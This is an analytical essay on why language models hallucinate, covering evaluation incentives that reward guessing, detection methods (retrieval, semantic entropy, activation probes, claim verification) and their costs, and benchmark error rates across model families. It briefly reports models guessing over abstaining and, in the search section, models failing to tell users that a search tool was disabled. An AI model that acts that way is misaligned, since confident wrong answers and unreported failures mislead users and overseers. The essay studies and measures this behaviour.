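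How often a model should abstain depends on the user. Suppose a user gains 1 point from a right answer and loses *k* points from a wrong one. They should want an answer only if its chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). For a quiz player who loses a tenth of a point for a wrong answer, the threshold is 9%. For a patient asking about a dose, who might lose 99 points, it is 99%. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm differs between tasks and users. A test can avoid this problem by stating a confidence target. In ordinary use, few people will state one, so the developer has to choose it for them.

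Better benchmarks would not remove the commercial reasons for choosing a low threshold. If customers prefer a chatbot that always answers, a developer could lose them by training its model to abstain. Training on human preferences may not solve this either. In tests by Wei and colleagues, one standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raised Llama's average closed-book error rate from 53.1% to 57.8%. Such methods do reduce some common misconceptions, so their effect seems to depend on the kind of error and on what the raters can recognize.

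### Changing the scoreboards

Kalai and colleagues consider the remaining problem partly social, because a new hallucination test has little influence if most of the established tests still reward guessing. They cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, which found that hallucination benchmarks had not been widely adopted. They therefore want the organizations that run the main leaderboards to change their scoring.

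The change would require little computing power, because a test's maintainers would just add a sentence to each question and use a different scoring formula. But new scores would not be comparable with old ones, so the maintainers would have to retest older models. They would also have to agree on targets, and a developer whose model ranks first under the old rules has little reason to support new ones.

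A developer can act before leaderboards change if it accepts a lower accuracy score. In the experiments, closed-book accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower with the three-way reward than with the right-or-wrong reward, which could move a model down several places in a close ranking. The successor to o4-mini scored only two points lower than o4-mini, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI also reported abstentions and errors alongside accuracy for these models. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, states that expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

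Some newer tests already penalize errors. AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which in effect sets a 50% confidence target. A model that guesses often can still do well under this rule. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set the test's accuracy record of 57% in April 2026, but it gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. Those figures imply that roughly 38% of all its answers were wrong, for a score of nearly 20. At a 75% target, its score would be about −55.

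The established tests seem to have changed less. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues restated the argument in their April 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and still described accuracy as a dominant headline metric. In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues also wrote that training and evaluation tend to reward guessing.

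## The view that the price of checking answers is the barrier

A developer can also check each answer before the user sees it, without changing the model. Writing in The Conversation in September 2025, Wei Xing argued that estimating uncertainty and abstaining often would cost too much for consumer chatbots, but would be worth paying for where errors are expensive. If so, developers could already remove many hallucinations, but for most answers the benefit doesn't justify the cost.

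Developers can give a model documents to answer from, check whether several sampled answers agree, look for signs of error inside the model, or have a second model or a tool verify the answer. Because detecting an error doesn't supply the right answer, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur's *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) separates detection from mitigation, which corrects or removes the error.

### Answering from retrieved documents

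In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds the best ones to the prompt. The model writes its answer from them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends this method for medicine because a hospital can approve the sources in advance, and because the model can abstain more safely when those sources contain no evidence.

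Retrieval is most useful for rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a closed-book model would need 10^18 parameters to match a system that could retrieve documents. Retrieval adds computation mainly because the model has to process more text. At 100 tokens per passage, three passages add 300 tokens to the prompt, and 300 passages add 30,000.

The search can fail, and the model can misread the results. Suppose the search returns the right passage for 90% of questions and the model reads it correctly 95% of the time. If the model abstains whenever the search fails, it gives false answers to 4.5% of questions. If it guesses instead, and always guesses wrong, it gives false answers to 14.5%.

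*100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo* (Wood and Forbes, 2024) cites tests by the company Databricks in which none of 13 models answered more than 80% of questions correctly from retrieved text. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but small models have had similar trouble since. After Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to abstain, it still answered 19.4% of questions wrongly, even with documents to consult.

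Wood and Forbes describe a crude misreading by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model received a list of facts about calcium and an instruction to extract all facts about magnesium, and it attributed calcium's melting and boiling points to magnesium.

The documents can also be wrong. RAGTruth, a collection of questions, passages and model replies, includes a passage that starts with the claim that there is no state minimum wage law and ends with the claim that 29 states have a minimum wage above the federal one. Another passage, on reheating chicken, goes from step 1 to step 4. A model that follows such a passage closely may repeat its mistakes.

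### A perfect score on 37 cases

Wood and Forbes, who work for the company Acurai, claim to have eliminated hallucinations on RAGTruth. They attribute all hallucinations to models confusing similar noun phrases, such as "calcium" and "magnesium". Their system tries to prevent this confusion in three steps.

1. It splits the question. A request for the chemical and physical properties of calcium and magnesium becomes four questions.
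2. It rewrites the passages as short statements and sends each question only the statements about its own subject.
3. It replaces confusing names and references with placeholders, then restores the originals in the answer. For example, it hides the company name "Cruise LLC" in a text that also mentions cruise control.

The third step is a cheap and sensible safeguard, because software can copy a reference exactly while a model may garble it. In one study that Wood and Forbes cite, ChatGPT got 93% wrong of the PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify medical papers.

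Wood and Forbes tested their system on 37 cases in which GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 had contradicted the passages. They judged the new answers themselves and found no deviations. By their calculation, a perfect score on 37 cases is compatible with a true success rate as low as 91%. By the same formula, a developer would need about 380 cases without a failure to support a success rate of 99%, and about 3.8 million to support an error rate of one in a million.

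The test included only cases that the model had previously got wrong, so it doesn't show how often the rewriting would spoil a right answer. It also lacks a control. Models vary their answers, so some of the 37 errors might have disappeared if Wood and Forbes had simply asked again.

The rewriting can lose information. One passage describes calcium as a poor conductor of electricity compared with most metals, but the rewritten version describes it only as a conductor.

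An answer also counts as a success here if it agrees with the passages, even if they are wrong. Wood and Forbes accept that a car company's chatbot should repeat the company's claim that its cars are the best. They acknowledge that their result applies only when the system receives a few relevant and factual passages, and that the extra processing raises running costs.

### Asking the same question ten times

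When a model guesses, it often guesses differently each time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step method that uses this variation to detect guesses without documents or labelled examples.

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are therefore one group.
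3. Calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln(*p*), where *p* is the share of answers in each group. (A more precise version weights the answers by the probabilities that the model gave them.)

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. A six-to-four split between those two answers would give an entropy of 0.67. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which gives an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three answers.

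Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

To see what such scores mean for users, suppose a detector checks the answers of the Guesser from the earlier example, which gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Suppose also that the detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the developer sets the threshold so that the detector mistakenly withholds 20% of the right answers.

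| AUROC | Wrong answers withheld | Wrong answers shown | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 24.0 | 30% |
| 0.71 | 48% | 15.7 | 22% |
| 0.79 | 62% | 11.5 | 17% |
| 0.87 | 77% | 6.8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 83% | 5.0 | 8% |

At the same threshold, the AUROC would have to be about 0.996 to reduce the error rate when answering to 0.1%.

Generating the additional answers takes the most computation. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the computation such methods need grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers sampled. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 20 answers. The system also has to compare the answers with one another. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes 90 judgements.

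Using fewer samples takes less compute but misses some of the uncertainty. A model that chose evenly among 365 birthdays would have an entropy of 5.90, but the entropy measured across ten samples cannot exceed 2.30. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) reduces this bias by estimating how many meanings are missing from the sample, much as singletons help to estimate how many facts are missing from a dataset.

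Long replies take more computation to check because they contain many claims. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, or about seven per biography. They turned each claim into questions and sampled three new answers to each question. At two questions per claim, checking one biography would take about 42 extra answers.

Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated the difference as uncertainty, although both answers were right.

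### Errors that the model repeats every time

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors for which 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, which is roughly chance or worse. On other errors, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92. The failure follows almost directly from how they selected the errors, because answers that all have the same meaning have a semantic entropy of zero.

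How common these errors are matters more. In two families of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while consistent ones stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Sampling can therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors. If 10 of the Guesser's 30 errors were consistent, even a perfect test of agreement would miss those 10, however many answers it sampled.

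Models tend to differ in the errors they make consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, and trained a small network to detect signs of error in the second model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They combined the result with that of the same test on the first model.

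Having a second model read the answers raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on science questions from 0.83 to 0.85 when the second model had 3 billion parameters, and to 0.88 when it had 70 billion. Reading an answer once takes much less computation than writing ten more, but the developer has to run two models.

### Looking for signs of error inside the model

A probe is a small program that estimates the risk of error from a model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Some probes learn to predict semantic entropy without sampling, which according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) avoids a 5- to 10-fold increase in computation at inference. If an answer takes 30 tokens, ten samples add about 300 tokens, while a probe can work from the activations for the question alone. The developer still has to do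 the sampling once, to train the probe.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to detect invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them.

1. They asked models for detailed text on subjects including famous people, scientific topics and court cases.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and marked each name, date or citation as supported or unsupported. Items for which it found too little information counted as hallucinations.
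3. They trained a probe to predict these labels. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability for each token.

Each item receives the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong.

For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Also training a small adapter raised the AUROC to 0.90. The probes could also detect wrong answers to mathematics problems, although their training covered only invented names, dates and similar items.

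Farquhar and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their classifier, trained on a model's activations, had an average AUROC of 0.69, well below that of semantic entropy, and it did even worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The training data probably explains part of the difference. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 short questions from each set, while Obeso and colleagues used long texts with a label for every token. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained transferred well from long texts to short answers, but not the other way round.

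*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a weighted sum is too simple to capture some signs of error and uses a small neural network instead.

### Why a detector needs examples of mistakes

The labels were the expensive part of Obeso and colleagues' method. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that labelled mistakes are also valuable in principle. It adapts Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, in which an adversary secretly picks a language from a known list and reveals its valid strings one at a time. The detector can check whether the model can produce a given string. It must decide whether the model ever produces an invalid string, and it succeeds if its answers are correct from some point on.

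Karbasi and colleagues show that a detector can always succeed only if the examples are enough to identify the language, which they usually are not. The whole-number example used earlier shows why. There, the secret language contains either every number or, beyond some cut-off, only the even ones. The model under test can produce every number. The adversary can then defeat any detector:

1. Reveal 1, 2, 3 and so on until the detector declares the model reliable. It must do so eventually, because the true language may contain every number.
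2. Reveal only even numbers until the detector declares that the model hallucinates. It must do so eventually, because the true language may contain no more odd numbers.
3. Reveal the odd numbers skipped in step 2, and return to step 1.

The adversary eventually reveals every number, so the model was reliable all along, but the detector never stops changing its verdict. (Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which each language contains the multiples of one number. Detection is in fact possible there, because the greatest common divisor of the revealed numbers eventually identifies the language.)

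Detection becomes possible for every list of languages when the detector also sees labelled mistakes. Suppose the adversary has to reveal every string and label it valid or invalid. The detector declares that the model hallucinates as soon as it finds a string labelled invalid that the model can produce. If the model hallucinates, such a string must eventually appear.

The theorem doesn't rule out useful detectors that learn without labels, such as semantic entropy. Semantic entropy makes mistakes, though, and it uses disagreement between samples, which the theorem's detector cannot observe. The theorem also doesn't show that labelling is affordable, because it assumes that somebody will eventually label every possible statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled mistakes are enough and what happens if some labels are wrong.

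Wrong labels are a practical problem. A person who checked 50 of the labels in Obeso and colleagues' data agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test, the labelling system found 729 of the 904 errors (81%) deliberately inserted into Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

Labelling is more affordable because developers can reuse the labels. Obeso and colleagues found that labelled text from one model could train effective probes for others, and they published their data. If labelling cost $1 per reply, 25,000 replies would cost $25,000, or 0.0025 cents per answer for a service that gave a billion answers.

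### Verifying claims one by one

The most thorough check splits a reply into separate claims, searches for evidence on each one and has a model judge whether the evidence supports it. Obeso and colleagues consider this too slow and expensive to run while a model is writing, because one sentence can contain tens of claims and each may require several searches and calls to a model. At ten claims per sentence and three searches per claim, a 20-sentence reply would need 600 searches.

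Their own labelling system roughly indicates how accurate such checks are, because it also combined a strong model with web search. Suppose a reply contains 50 names and dates, of which 5 are invented. At the rates measured on the Wikipedia passages, the system would catch 4 of the 5 but also flag about 7 of the 45 correct ones, so only 36% of its warnings would be justified.

A model can also check its own work before giving a final answer, as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes. This requires no search, but the model may mark its own mistake as correct, as it does with consistent errors. Calculators and software tests cost little to run and are much more dependable, but they can check few claims.

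The clinical paper aims to reduce the risk of hallucinations with several layers of safeguards, not to eliminate them. If one check withholds 62% of wrong answers and another withholds 77%, and their failures are independent, together they let through about 9% of wrong answers. If each also withholds 20% of right answers, together they withhold 36% of them. Failures are seldom fully independent, since a false claim that many websites repeat may mislead both the model and the search.

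### When a check pays for itself

Whether a check is worth its price depends on six quantities. *C* is the cost of checking one answer, *V* is the value of a right answer and *L* is the loss from a false one. The check withholds a share *r* of wrong answers and, by mistake, a share *f* of right ones. If the model's error rate without the check is *e*, the check pays for itself when:

*e* × *r* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *V*

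The left side is the loss that the check prevents. The right side is the price of the check plus the value of the right answers it withholds. The break-even error rate is therefore:

*e* = (*C* + *fV*) / (*rL* + *fV*)

If an answer costs 1 cent, ten extra samples cost 10 cents, a probe costs almost nothing, and claim-by-claim verification might cost $1. The table uses the accuracy figures above, in which sampling withholds 62% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the probe withholds 77% and 20%, and verification withholds 81% and 16%. The prices and values are hypothetical, except for the $5,000 court fine mentioned earlier.

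| Use | Value of a right answer | Loss from a false one | Break-even: ten samples | Break-even: probe | Break-even: verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual question | $0.05 | $0.10 | never pays | 11% | never pays |
| Office research | $1 | $20 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 7.1% |
| Legal citation | $20 | $5,000 | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The example supports Xing on sampling and verification. Neither is worth the cost for casual questions, even if every answer is wrong, but both are worth it for legal citations when the model is wrong once in 500 answers. His point about computing costs is weaker for probes, because a probe is worth using on casual questions once the error rate exceeds 11%.

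His point about abstention is harder to answer. If each withheld answer also cost the company 5 cents because some users switched to a competitor, the break-even rate for the probe would rise from 11% to 34%. Developers who set a confidence target face the same trade-off, however they estimate confidence.

At the break-even rate, a buyer also has no financial reason to remove further errors. A company that weighs costs this way will tolerate some hallucinations even if it could prevent them.

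Falling token prices make checking more worthwhile, mainly for low-stakes questions. If the price fell tenfold, ten samples would cost 1 cent, and sampling would be worth its cost for casual questions at error rates above 28%. For legal citations, the break-even error rate would hardly change, because computing costs only 10 cents, while right answers withheld by mistake cost about $4 per question.

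The price of an answer may also fall more slowly than the price of a token, because newer methods use more tokens. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to report its confidence, its average reply grew from 92 tokens to 249, so the price per token would have to fall by 63% to keep the cost per reply the same. Checking an answer by sampling repeats the extra tokens in every sample. If a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 30-token answer, ten samples add about 30,000 tokens, compared with 300 without the reasoning. The check would then cost ten times as much even if the price per token fell by 90%.

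Some costs don't depend on tokens. A law firm could have a person review the citations that a detector flags instead of discarding every flagged citation. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the sampling check would flag about a fifth of its answers. At $15 each, the reviews would add about $3 per answer and, if the reviewer made no mistakes, prevent about $31 in expected losses. The firm would still face about $19 in expected losses per answer from errors that the detector missed.

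## What measured error rates show as models have grown

A model's error rate on a test depends on how much it knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

A model with an accuracy of 60% and a guessing rate of 50%, for example, has an error rate of 20%.

If data, model size or training compute is the barrier, accuracy should rise slowly as developers spend more on them, with most of the gains on well-known facts. If methods are the barrier, developers should be able to make models guess much less often even if accuracy doesn't rise. If the barrier is the resources needed to check answers, models should make few errors when they can search and many when they can't. The theorems about all possible inputs and about unlimited good data do not imply any particular error rate, so test scores cannot confirm or refute them.

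### Closed-book accuracy since 2024

SimpleQA makes it possible to compare models released since 2024. It contains 4,326 short questions, collected by Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, with answers that don't change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. One person wrote each question and its answer, another answered it independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. A reply that contradicts the reference answer counts as wrong, even if the model hedges.

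In the first results, from November 2024, GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong. Its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, got 8.6% right and 90.5% wrong. The most accurate model was o1-preview, with 42.7% right.

If GPT-4o's training text included Wikipedia, as is usual, missing data cannot explain most of its failures. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions (81%). Even if GPT-4o failed every question without a Wikipedia source, its failures on questions with one would still make up about 43% of all questions. More likely causes are too few mentions of each fact, too little model capacity or too little training.

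*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the SimpleQA set to 1,000 questions with better-checked answers. GPT-4o got 34.4% of these right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.3%. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, more than double the accuracy of GPT-4o, which came out about a year and a half earlier.

The gain extended beyond popular subjects. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test of questions that many users had shown interest in, with answers all supported by Wikipedia. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, errors on this test fell by 35%. On SimpleQA Verified, which has more obscure questions, the share of questions not answered correctly fell from 45.5% to 27.9%, a relative drop of 39%.

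These tests leave out the most obscure facts, on which even the largest open model Li tested did badly without reasoning. Accuracy has therefore risen quickly on moderately obscure facts but much less on the rarest.

### The rise on PersonQA in 2025

Newer OpenAI models did worse than an older one on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about people. OpenAI reported the first two columns of this table in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. The other columns can be calculated from those two if both are shares of all questions.

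| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

OpenAI's explanation for o3 was that the model made more claims overall, so it got more right and more wrong. For o4-mini, OpenAI added that smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. It also said that the cause needed more research.

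The figures fit this account. If o3 had guessed at the same rate as o1, its error rate would have been about 12%, below o1's 16%, because it could answer more questions correctly. But it answered 92% of the questions, compared with o1's 63%. Right answers rose by 12 percentage points and wrong ones by 17. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions that o1 attempted, about 41% of its additional answers were right. Answers like these raise the score on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers, but lower it on a test with a confidence target of 50%.

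The system card does not establish why the newer models guessed more. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning, and in the *TruthRL* experiments described earlier, rewarding only right answers almost eliminated abstention. The same may have happened here, but OpenAI has not published the rewards it used.

The next generation partly reversed the change. On SimpleQA Verified, o3 abstained on 0.7% of questions and GPT-5 on 5.4%. Their accuracy was almost the same, so the error rate fell from 47.7% to 43.7%. Among the smaller models, the error rate fell from 73.5% for o4-mini to 23.1% for its successor, much as it had on the original SimpleQA.

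### Accuracy and guessing in larger and smaller models

The next table compares models within three families, from smallest to largest. The accuracies come from Haas and colleagues, and the other figures are derived from their results. The developers have not published the models' sizes, but the way they sell the models makes the order within each family clear.

| Family | Model | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate |
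|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 98% |
| Claude 4 | Sonnet | 12.5% | 21.4% | 24% |
| Claude 4 | Opus | 19.2% | 16.3% | 20% |

Accuracy rises with model size in every family, but the guessing rate does not fall consistently. It is much higher in GPT-5 than in its smaller versions, and slightly lower in Claude Opus 4 than in Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the same accuracy, but Flash Lite gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

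Earlier models varied in the same way. On the original SimpleQA, accuracy rose from 5.1% for Claude 3 Haiku to 23.5% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, but the error rate also rose, from 19.6% to 36.9%. When it didn't answer correctly, the larger model more often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

Among models with published parameter counts, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose with size, but larger models did not consistently guess less. Two Nvidia models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, had better net scores (right answers minus wrong ones) than others of similar or larger size.

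In September 2026, the lowest guessing rate listed by Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, was 1%. It belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. A model that small can store few of the facts in the test, so its low rate mainly shows that it abstains on nearly everything it doesn't know. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim that a small model can sometimes identify its limits more easily than a large one.

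### Expert questions on AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues used a program based on GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics. The program removed ambiguous questions and tested the rest on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Each model is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. An accurate reply with the wrong level of detail counts as partly correct. The following table combines their results with later ones. Some entries are calculated from rounded figures and may be off by a point or more.

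| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 40% | 85% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
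| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, revised test | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, revised test | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which reported that the model was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version, so its results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

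The error rate fell from 39% for Grok 4 to 24% for Claude Fable 5.1, while the guessing rate rose from 64% to 73%, so the whole improvement came from greater knowledge. GPT-6 Astra scored one point higher than Fable 5.1 on the original test and had an accuracy of at most 65%, so at most about 21% of its answers were wrong.

Google's models, by contrast, improved by making fewer errors. In results Artificial Analysis published when GPT-5.5 was new, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 56% and a net score of at most 20, so it was wrong on at least 36% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was no more accurate but scored 33, so it was wrong on at most 23%, a drop of more than a third.

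About 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's attempted answers were wrong, leaving aside partly correct ones. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate in the revised test, at 4%. It was not among the top three by net score, which implies an accuracy of at most about 48% and an error rate of 2% to 4%.

Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5, which came second in the revised test with a net score of 48, may have too. At a 75% confidence target, however, Fable 5.1's results would earn about 2 points per 100 questions and Carbon's about 45.

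Anthropic also tests models on 100Q-Hard, a set of hard closed-book questions written by people. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model answered 60.1% of the questions correctly and gave uncertain answers to 12.9%, leaving 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly.

### How much one instruction changes

The research institute Epoch AI ran an experiment on the same 1,000 questions, described on its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the time, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI then added a short instruction telling the models that the task was a guessing game without penalties. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

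This is good evidence that guessing depends heavily on what a model infers the user wants, so a low guessing rate on one test may not carry over to another setting. On AA-Omniscience, where the instructions favour abstention, Gemini 3.1 Pro must have abstained or given a partly correct answer on at least 21% of the questions. That test also used different questions, but a user who asks a question without such instructions may get more guesses.

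Epoch AI has used the added instruction for all its published scores since August 2026. These scores measure knowledge more cleanly, but they no longer show whether a model tends to abstain rather than guess.

### Results with search

Search almost eliminates errors on the same short questions. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, while the best model they tested without tools got 55.3% right. The people who wrote the original SimpleQA questions had to link to a web page supporting each answer, so a search should be able to find it.

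Models make more errors when searches are harder. According to Google DeepMind, errors on FACTS Search, which tests models with a search tool, fell by 55% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 35% on the closed-book part of the same suite. But no model reached 70% on the full suite, which also tests answers about images and supplied documents.

A careful model should tell the user when search is unavailable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that disabled the search tool on a task that would normally require it, then counted how often the final reply did not mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to mention it about ten times as often as Astra. The card does not attribute this improvement to any one change in training.

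### Summaries of supplied text

Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has tracked errors in language models' summaries since 2023. It gives each model a set of articles to summarize, and a detection program scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with its article. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

By late 2025, the leading models had become hard to tell apart on this test. According to Plushcap, a website that summarizes company blogs, Vectara therefore replaced the test's 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, including longer and more complex ones from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Error rates on the old and new sets are not comparable.

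A low rate can also reflect the limits of the detector. On sets of difficult cases, even the best detectors are right only about half the time. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, therefore developed FaithJudge, in which a language model judges new replies with the help of examples that people have annotated. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates for 12 models, including these:

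| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 16.4% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 20.7% |

Model size has little visible effect in this test, where the facts are already in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than the larger Pro version, and the Mistral model did better than a Qwen model three times its size. GPT-4.5, which Coveney and Succi criticized for its cost, had the same error rate as GPT-4.1. But on closed-book questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was twice as accurate as Flash. This difference is what we should expect if larger models do better because they store more facts, since stored facts are of little use when the prompt supplies them.

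This evidence gives less support to the view that checking is the main barrier. These models were given the relevant text, and at least 6% of their replies still contained something the text did not support.

### Errors in ordinary conversations

Most questions that people ask a chatbot are easier than those in SimpleQA. For the system card of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, OpenAI tested its models on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access looked for errors. The technology website Aigazine reports these results for the reasoning versions:

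| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The second column is more relevant to users, because a reply can contain many claims. At GPT-5.2's rate, a service that answered a billion questions a day would send 58 million replies with a major error. That rate is still far lower than the 44% of SimpleQA Verified questions that GPT-5 got wrong. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so error rates did not fall with every release.

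OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on real conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error users had reported. The difference was largest when the models had little time to reason. OpenAI warns that these conversations were especially likely to produce hallucinations, so the error rates are much higher than in normal use. The rates are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often users see a false statement.

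### What the tests cannot show

Choosing questions that models have answered wrongly exaggerates error rates and can exaggerate progress. SimpleQA includes only questions for which at least one of four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Suppose two models each know a random half of 1,000 facts, and a tester keeps only the 500 questions the first model fails. The first model then scores zero and the second about 50%, although both know the same number of facts.

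Haas and colleagues' results show signs of this effect. For their new set, they favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are right, was 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one. The two Claude 4 models, successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 4 points lower, but o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher.

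Errors in the answer key make progress look smaller than it is, because they lower the best models' scores most. Haas and colleagues removed questions with conflicting sources and allowed a margin of error for many numerical answers. Together, these changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 54.0 to 58.4. For example, the original grading rules had rejected 8,333 as the number of United Nations volunteers in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282.

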